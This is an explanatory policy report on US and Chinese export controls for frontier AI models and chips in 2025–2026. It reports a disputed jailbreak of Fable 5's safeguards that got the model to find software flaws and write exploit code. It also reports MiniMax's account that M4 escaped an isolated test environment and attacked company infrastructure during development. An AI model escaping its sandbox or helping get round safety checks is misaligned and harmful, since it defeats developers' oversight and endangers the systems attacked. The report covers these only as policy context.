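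A company may also want to release a model when its government should stop the release. In Commey's account, a private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm that it bears itself. Suppose a release would earn a company 4 and cause harm of 8 to its country. If the company expects to bear a quarter of that harm through lawsuits and lost reputation, it weighs a loss of 2 against the gain of 4 and releases the model.

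Companies that give models away usually have commercial reasons. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes openness as a competitive choice that can cut a developer's costs or help it enter price-sensitive markets. Bostrom says openness also helps companies hire researchers, who like to publish their work. If the market changes, a company may close its next model for reasons unrelated to national security.

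Governments are divided as well. An official responsible for exports wants foreign customers to depend on American models, while one responsible for security may not want them to have the best ones. An October essay in Phenomenal World (2025) described how American technology companies' search for foreign markets had helped shift US policy from restricting technology towards exporting the whole "American AI technology stack", from chips to models. Eight months later the same administration ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users. Selling hosted access abroad while keeping the weights at home could satisfy both kinds of official until they disagree about a particular model or customer.

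A government may also use security as an excuse to protect its own industry. A July 2026 column in Business Standard argues that most of the trade restrictions governments have justified on security grounds in recent years were really economic nationalism. It also suggests that the June directive may have been partly an attempt to pressure Anthropic, which had tried to limit how the Pentagon used its technology. But the column says it is too early to dismiss the security reasons for restricting AI. China had been using cheap models to extend its economic power, so if it is now considering limits on them, it may have real security concerns.

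That is some evidence, but a state could also restrict exports for economic reasons. It might want to keep foreign competitors from learning from its best models, or to make customers pay for hosted access instead of downloading the weights. The details of a restriction are better evidence of the state's motive than the announcement. If the motive is security, the government should apply the same rule to every company whose models have the dangerous capability. It should also relax the rule once an equally capable model is freely available, unless it can explain why another release would add much harm.

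Other restrictions deserve more suspicion. A domestic ban on foreign open-weight models, for example, does not keep them from foreign attackers, and it protects domestic companies that sell hosted access. There can still be a security case for such a ban in a defence ministry or a power station, where a hidden fault in the model could do serious damage. That case is much weaker for a shop that uses the model to answer customers' emails.

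## How has the United States controlled access to its models?

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration put the weights of some AI models on the list of items that need an export licence. The Trump administration never enforced that rule. In June 2026 it restricted two models from one company by letter, and withdrew the restriction 18 days later. In November it took weights off the list and tightened the rules on chips.

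### A rule that never took effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. For chips, the rule divided the world into three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Israel, could buy them up to a cap, and data-centre operators that met strict security conditions could get more.

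The rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Developers would have needed a licence to send those weights abroad, with an exception for companies from the allied group. Foreign customers could still have used the models through a hosted service.

The rule exempted open-weight models, and its abstract in the Federal Register mentions only "closed-weight" models. American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, and requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. BIS also judged at the time that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks. It exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so the control would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

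The exemption would have let a company publish its best weights for everyone, including the Chinese army, even though it would have needed permission to sell a copy to a bank in Mumbai. Few companies had a reason to publish, because developers of the best closed models made their money by selling access to them. The rule therefore relied on developers' commercial interests to keep the most capable weights private.

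Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). American companies and allied governments had protested against the rule, mostly because of its limits on chips.

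In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which supported both open weights and exports. The plan argued that American open models could become global standards in business and research, and it left the decision to publish weights to developers. It also directed the Commerce Department to help companies sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. But it also called for the government to test frontier models for security risks, which came to dominate policy less than a year later.

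### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. It also required them to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

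A developer that took part could ask the government whether an unfinished model was likely to be covered. If it was, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some people in the industry had wanted 14.

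The order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing. This limits only the powers created by that section, so the government can still require licences under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two models.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the voluntary review existed. But the company says it spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private organisations.

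Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Under the export rules, "foreign person" includes most people in the United States on work visas but excludes permanent residents.

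Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it turned the models off for Americans too. The legal site Mondaq reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, it might be able to comply with a similar order without cutting off all users.

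On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, probably because officials could name its users in advance.

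The original order was aimed at foreigners and never barred American citizens from using either model. But few large organisations employ only citizens and permanent residents, and Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners. As a result, the government drew up a list of American organisations that could have the model.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick's letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce can restore the requirement if Anthropic breaks those commitments or circumstances change.

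Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was available again only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners at home and abroad. The company had promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

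### The disputed jailbreak

The first letter gave no specific reason for the order. The government's case came mostly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes his account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

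The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government saw a danger because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A broad enough jailbreak would give the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found such a jailbreak.

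Anthropic denies this. The company says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could write it, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. An American order cannot stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from offering its model, so by Anthropic's account the shutdown kept very little from attackers.

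This argument about marginal risk is convincing if the jailbreak could do only what the report demonstrated. The government needed to know what else the same method could unlock. Anthropic says that the method was narrow and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But Anthropic was describing its own product and had a strong commercial reason to get the model back online.

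The outcome of the dispute doesn't settle who was right. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier and says it blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often than the old one did. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. If so, some government experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Commerce issued its order. But the government may have insisted on the new classifier because it thought the old one had missed something important.

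The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* gives a different, second-hand explanation, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Better jailbreak protection on Fable 5 wouldn't address that problem, since Mythos 5 has weaker safeguards by design. Anthropic would have needed better checks on its partners and their accounts.

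Some people suspected a political motive for the June order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking ability. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group, so the government's security concern seems to have extended beyond Anthropic, even though it used export controls only against that company.

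CEPA, a policy institute, considers the order irrelevant to the real problem and argues that officials overstated the added risk, because much commercial software already has flaws that attackers can exploit. According to Baran, more than 100 security researchers also objected because the shutdown interfered with legitimate defensive work. Their objections resemble Commey's concern that restriction can delay defenders more than attackers, although 18 days is short compared with the months that either may need to find a substitute.

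### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The process is also quicker inside the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review a company's application for an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June letter had not gone through this review and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said CAISI was the part of Commerce that assessed models.

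Commerce based the letter on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One lets BIS require a licence for an item that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That risk was plausible because Mythos 5 is good at hacking. But Commerce used the power to restrict every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that.

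The other power allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the steps the law requires before it identifies such a technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

Even if Commerce could control the models, it had to show that using them counts as an export. Sending a controlled file abroad is clearly an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, so is revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which is treated as sending it to that person's home country. The rule fits model weights fairly well, since an Anthropic engineer from India who works directly with the weights has arguably received the technology. But someone in India who types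 a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer.

BIS itself had long taken the same view of ordinary software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of a program is not an export if the user receives neither its source code nor the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power.

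Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might reply. Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to receiving the technology, because distillation lets users extract the model's abilities through its answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, which companies usually distribute as object code, the version a computer runs. With a lot of work, a skilled programmer can reconstruct some of the human-readable source code from the object code. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so the possibility of distillation seems a weak reason to include a model's answers.

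That comparison seems right for an ordinary user who asks a few questions. It is less reassuring when someone sends millions of requests through fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says three Chinese developers did. But concern about bulk extraction would be a better reason to limit that kind of use than to ban every foreign customer.

Commerce could instead argue that particular answers are exports. A working plan for an attack might count as information needed to develop controlled hacking software, in which case giving it to a foreigner would require a licence. Rozenshtein thinks this theory is arguable. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter named the models and no particular kind of answer. The theory would also give Commerce little reason to ban access to everything else if safeguards reliably blocked the dangerous answers, so the legal argument depends in part on the dispute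 about the jailbreak.

Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the court may decide it has nothing left to rule on. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. If no court rules on the powers Commerce claimed, Commerce can claim them again the next time it wants to restrict a model.

### Who chooses the customers?

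The government continued to influence who could use the newest models after Commerce lifted the order. OpenAI had already said on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was releasing a new model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable process.

In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government now decided which organisations could use such models. Two unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic needed approval for its Glasswing partners, as did OpenAI for its partners in Daybreak, a similar programme. The White House said participation was voluntary.

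The executive order partly supports the White House, because it only invites developers to choose partners together with the government. But the June letters make CNBC's sources more credible, because Lutnick had approved a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 and said he could change it at any time.

Kessler's testimony shows how a voluntary process can pressure companies. A committee member asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the process in the executive order. A developer may refuse, but it knows that the government gave Anthropic only about an hour and a half to cut off every foreign customer.

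This arrangement has some security advantages. Officials may know about threats that a company doesn't, and they can act on a new model before anyone has written a suitable rule. They can also give power grids or hospitals access to a scarce model when its developer would have overlooked them. But the government could leave a company off the list for criticising the president, and outsiders would find that hard to detect unless the criteria were published.

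Members of both parties questioned this way of making policy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major decisions through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but said he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

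### The November rule on chips

Commerce's November 2026 rule on rented chips defines what it restricts much more precisely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But the subsidiary could rent the same chips from someone else's data centre.

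The new licence requirement applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from restricted countries. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries, so a Chinese company's Singapore office counts as Chinese. These details come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

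A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H200 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold equals the combined TPP of about 760 H200s.

That is enough to hold about 38 copies of Kimi K3, at 20 chips each. Running at 40% of their top speed, the chips would take about four months to match the computation DeepSeek used to train V3, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the old rule on weights. So the limit makes it much harder to rent enough chips in one place to train a frontier model, but it leaves plenty for running a downloaded one.

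The rule combines the computing power of data centres that work as a single system, so an operator cannot get round the limit by splitting one cluster among several buildings. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected data centres. This would be a slow way to train a large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running many separate copies of a model.

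The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. Data centres that were providing more than the limit when the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may be unable to buy more American chips.

Suppliers now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there may pass them on. They don't need one if the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and they report the shipment. A supplier can therefore ship chips to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but has to apply for one to supply a Malaysian competitor.

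The November rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because it regulates the shipment of the physical chip and doesn't treat remote use as an export. Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows about how a data centre will use the chip. Morrison Foerster still calls some of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre rentals contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

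### What is still restricted?

The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, so closed weights no longer have their own entry on the control list, however much computation was used to train them. The exemption for open weights matters less now that there is no general control to exempt them from.

Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 has needed an export licence since 30 June, unless Commerce has privately restored the requirement. When Commerce lifted the controls, an arrangement between Anthropic and the government still limited access to Mythos 5. The public may not know about every restriction, because an is-informed letter goes only to the company concerned. The June order became public because Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

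Model developers have no equivalent of the 12 million threshold, which chip suppliers can use to work out whether they need a licence. The test for covered frontier models is classified, and Commerce has never said what result would make it send another letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical limits that apply to every developer. Until it does, developers can best find out whether the government will object to a new model by showing it to the government first.

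## Why did China propose licences for models its companies had given away?

On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed requiring companies to get a licence to send the weights of their largest or best AI models abroad. Chinese developers had already published many such weights for anyone to download, with the government's encouragement. The proposal would not apply to those copies, and the Commerce Ministry promised to license new open releases almost as soon as companies reported them. Open releases could therefore continue, but the government would know about each one in advance and could later decide to stop one.

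### Why the companies published their weights

Chinese developers were behind American ones and had to win over foreign users who didn't know them. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, publishing weights and technical designs cost them revenue but earned them trust, recognition and users around the world. Because they were behind, they also had less revenue to lose than a leader would.

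A shortage of advanced chips probably gave them another reason. A company that hosts its model needs enough chips to answer every request, but people who download a model use their own. The shortage also affects how companies design models. The Shanghai developer MiniMax introduced its M4 model on 3 December 2026. According to Mediasat's *Китайская MiniMax представила ИИ-модель M4, оптимизированную для чипов Huawei, а не Nvidia* (2026), the company's main constraint was the fast memory attached to AI chips, so its engineers built M4 to keep as little data there as possible.

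The state supported open release. President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in his opening speech at the 2026 World AI Conference. On 20 July an industry ministry official announced that Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026).

### From private talks to a draft

The next day, the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Ministry was consulting large AI and chip companies about tighter export controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, better known abroad as Z.AI, among the companies consulted.

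In October, the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published Announcement 48, which proposed 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts (商务部 (2026)). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. For all other technologies they only have to register the contract, as the Commerce Ministry explained when it last revised the catalogue (商务部 (2025)).

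The draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict 26. Among the AI technologies, it would prohibit 6 and restrict 17, according to the law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The prohibited technologies include AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft would also prohibit high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) used in such systems.

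Tools that help people find software flaws would need a licence if they performed above a certain level. So would some designs for AI and memory chips, and methods for making more than 10,000 AI chips work together. The list even includes translation between Chinese and minority languages.

### Which models would need a licence?

The announcement leaves the details to an annex, and news reports disagree about how its conditions for AI models combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a restriction on models that were trained on "important data" and that either have at least two trillion parameters (weights) or rank in the world's top ten. Chinese regulators use "important data" to mean information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. On this reading,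 a company could freely export even an enormous model trained only on other data.

The annex actually contains separate entries, as both Akin and JT&N describe it. One restricts models trained on important data, whatever their size. The other restricts the core technology of any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
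- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities when the company exports it.

JT&N adds that a model can qualify for an exclusion from the data entry and still need a licence under the other entry, which would make no sense if both conditions had to be met. The data entry excludes models if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of their training data and the developer meets several safety conditions. It also excludes data that anyone can lawfully obtain. Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese law, fall under a separate prohibition.

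The limit on computation would not have affected existing Chinese models. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, found that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 20 October, a fifth of the limit. But four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, exceeded two trillion parameters. MiniMax's M4 has since joined them with 2.74 trillion.

A model can be far above one limit and far below the other because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the model for each token. M4 uses 66 billion of its parameters at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so M4 would need about 250 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cover only 50 trillion.

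Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so a company could avoid the rule by staying just below two trillion. That may be difficult to keep up, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with between five and ten trillion.

The top-ten condition is the hardest to apply. ChinaTalk reports that the rankings can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, but that the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. A cheap model with ordinary abilities could qualify because many people use it. A model could also need a licence in October but not in March, if ten newer models had overtaken it by then.

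### What companies could still send abroad

Whether a model needs a licence can depend on how it reaches foreign users. The ministry set out the main cases in answers to journalists, which IT之家 reprinted in full in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How foreigners get a restricted model | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Online, through an app, website or other hosted service | Nothing |
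| As a lightweight version on their own device | Nothing |
| From weights that are already public | Nothing |
| From a new open release | A licence, meant to be automatic |
| From a copy in an overseas data centre owned by the Chinese developer | A licence, possibly automatic |
| From a copy in another company's overseas data centre | An ordinary licence |

Public technology is exempt from licensing, but a company would still need a licence to release a new model, because the weights are private until it publishes them.

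The ministry describes automatic licensing with a phrase that roughly means "report it and export it". A company would still have to file, but would not normally have to wait for officials to decide whether the release was a good idea. But Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says it is unclear what the process would mean in practice, and that the rules could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies (cited in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

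Open release could get round that last problem. A Chinese company that couldn't get permission to install its model in Amazon's data centres could publish the weights for Amazon to download. The draft would therefore most affect companies that want to keep a model private but still sell copies to selected foreign customers. More companies may soon be in that position. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

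Publishing weights also doesn't release everything a company knows. The draft covers training checkpoints, source code and methods for training or running a model more efficiently. A company might publish a model's weights and still need a licence to share its training code with a foreign partner.

### Registration began at once

The licence rules are only proposals, but since 16 October companies have had to register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand. This applies even to exports that were already under way. Companies must register if they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it to foreigners, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

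ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the companies had to reverse the deal after reviews by China's Commerce Ministry and economic planning agency. Under the new rules, officials could apply export controls to a similar sale.

Companies have to decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The registration form has questions about who will receive the technology, what they will use it for and how secret it is. It also has a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open releases, since people can download a file without signing a contract.

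DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have registered. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said both had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan (2026) reported the post in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* but had not verified it, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

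The post's wording is odd because registration is not supposed to be a licence. According to JT&N, registration is meant to keep track of exports and guard against risks. If companies gain "rights" by registering, officials may already be using the process to approve releases, but the wording may also just be loose.

M4 will be an early test of whether approval is as automatic as the ministry says. With 2.74 trillion parameters, it is well within the draft's scope. MiniMax offered the model online immediately and hoped to publish its weights within several weeks, after internal and independent safety checks. A long delay after those checks are finished would suggest that approval is less automatic than the ministry claims.

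### Does misuse explain it?

The ministry says it wants to stop AI from helping people attack sensitive computer systems. According to Global Times, its spokesperson warned that if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired AI that can generate malicious code, they could threaten China and the rest of humanity.

Good evidence supports this concern. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had already completed a simulated attack in official tests. MiniMax says that during M4's development, the model combined several unknown software flaws to escape from an isolated test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. MiniMax has reduced the public version's hacking abilities and will give a more capable version only to security researchers who meet its requirements.

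Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot also reduced the hacking abilities of recent models, and connect this to the government's proposal. But Z.AI had security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing it in August, two months before the draft came out, so companies also had their own reasons to be careful.

Concern about misuse explains the ban on malicious-code technology well, but not the rules for large models. A model's size or popularity is a poor measure of how much it would help a criminal. Under the draft, an open release would also get the easiest licence, even though it would give criminals a copy they could alter, while a copy installed for a foreign bank would need an ordinary licence. A government concerned mainly with misuse would have more reason to examine the open release closely than the bank's copy.

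### A lead, leverage and information

The ministry may also want to protect technologies in which Chinese companies are strong. The draft covers chip design, efficient training and large computing clusters, which are more useful to a competitor than to a criminal. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts said the update was partly meant to prevent the outflow of core technologies. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that China had a growing edge in AI, solar power and biotechnology.

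Chinese companies can have valuable methods even though China doesn't lead in AI overall. MiniMax admits that M4 is noticeably worse than the best foreign models, but the company's techniques for running a large model with little fast memory could help any competitor that is short of chips. But the rules would protect such methods only if companies kept them private, and MiniMax has described M4's design in a public technical report.

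Another possibility is that China wants something to bargain with. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that give China power over other countries, such as those for processing rare earths and making battery materials. In 2020 the government added algorithms to the catalogue after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold its American business. On 5 August 2026 China tightened controls on exports of drone-related goods to the United States in retaliation for American trade restrictions, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026).

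In August, however, the ministry named the American measures it was answering. It says Announcement 48 isn't aimed at any country, and it has attached no demand to it. Open weights also give China little to bargain with, since it could only threaten to withhold the next model. A licensing system would make that threat more believable, and China could also use it to reward friendly countries. The ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. These are reasons to think the controls could become useful in negotiations, but they aren't evidence that China wrote them for that purpose.

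The easiest explanation to support is that the government wants information. The ministry says registration will help it understand what companies want to export. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with temporary registration, and thinks officials are collecting data before they decide what to license. That motive explains why they made registration compulsory before settling the rules, but not what they will do with the information. It could help them identify dangerous exports, protect valuable technology or choose what to withhold from the United States.

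### Controlling copies instead of use

The American directive of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using two models online, while the Chinese draft would control copies of models and leave online use unrestricted. The policies differ partly because Chinese models spread largely through downloads, whereas Anthropic had never published its weights, so most foreigners could only use its models online.

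The ministry says its test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. When someone abroad queries a hosted model, they receive an answer, but the model itself does not move. American export officials had taken a similar view of ordinary software before June. The Chinese draft is closer to the AI Diffusion Rule, which set the same limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and allowed foreigners to use models online, although it exempted open weights. Chinese officials had easy access to that rule. A Commerce Ministry server holds a Chinese digest of it, 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), which its translators hoped government departments would find useful. In November the United States formally removed its control on weights, a few weeks after China proposed a similar one.

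Leaving online use unrestricted protects the companies' foreign income but would do little to stop a foreign competitor from distilling a model. This would be a large gap if the ministry's only aim were to protect a lead.

Chinese companies may also struggle to replace downloads with online services, because they would need many more chips. They could build data centres abroad with an automatic licence from China, but America's November rule makes it harder for them to rent large numbers of advanced chips there.

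### Waiting for the final catalogue

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. On 3 December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the changes as a proposal.

The last two revisions each took more than six months. The ministry opened the previous consultation on 2 January 2025 (Zhong 2025, *Nation plans tech export rule changes*) and published the final catalogue on 15 July. The revision before that took about a year, from late 2022 to December 2023. If this one takes about as long as either of those, the final version should appear between late April and autumn 2027.

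The rules may become narrower by then. *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 revision the ministry limited or clarified some of its proposed entries on frontier technologies after companies commented on them. Meanwhile, ChinaTalk points out that companies with models above the thresholds have a reason to publish them before the licence requirement takes effect.

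## How do states without frontier developers respond?

Decisions in Washington and Beijing also affect dependent states, which rely on frontier models built elsewhere. Every country except the United States and China is in this group. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which the top fifty general-purpose models all come from those two countries. After the American order of June 2026, governments in Europe and Asia asked for reliable access and promised to build more AI at home. Very few of them could afford to compete at the frontier, but cheaper measures can make the next cutoff less damaging.

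### What a cutoff takes away

The most urgent loss is in cyber defence. The order halted South Korea's participation in Project Glasswing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. Indian companies and government agencies had also received early access to Mythos that month and were evaluating it for security work, as Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* reports.

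Neehar Pathare, who runs the Indian security company 63SATS, said banks were designing automated tests around the new models. He expected that without the models, repairing a flaw would take weeks instead of hours. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) quotes him and another security executive, who thought the loss of Fable 5 hardly mattered but called the loss of Mythos 5 a setback. Pathare sells security services, and his estimate is a forecast, since the banks were still designing their tests.

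Restricting access to frontier models hinders attackers less than defenders, because attackers can use open-weight models or fraudulent accounts. A state that depends on foreign developers may therefore face attackers with nearly the best tools while its own defenders lack them.

A cutoff also interrupts ordinary business. Woodward and Rogoyski describe companies that had built the models into their operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Buying access through a large cloud platform didn't help, because the order applied to Anthropic and every platform lost the models at once. Customers usually had no claim under their contracts, and their continuity plans covered a supplier's failure but not a government order that barred the supplier from serving them.

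The third loss is bargaining power. A producer state can restore access to some countries before others and ask for something in return. A state with no good substitute for that access would find it hard to refuse. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in a deal that included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

### What officials said

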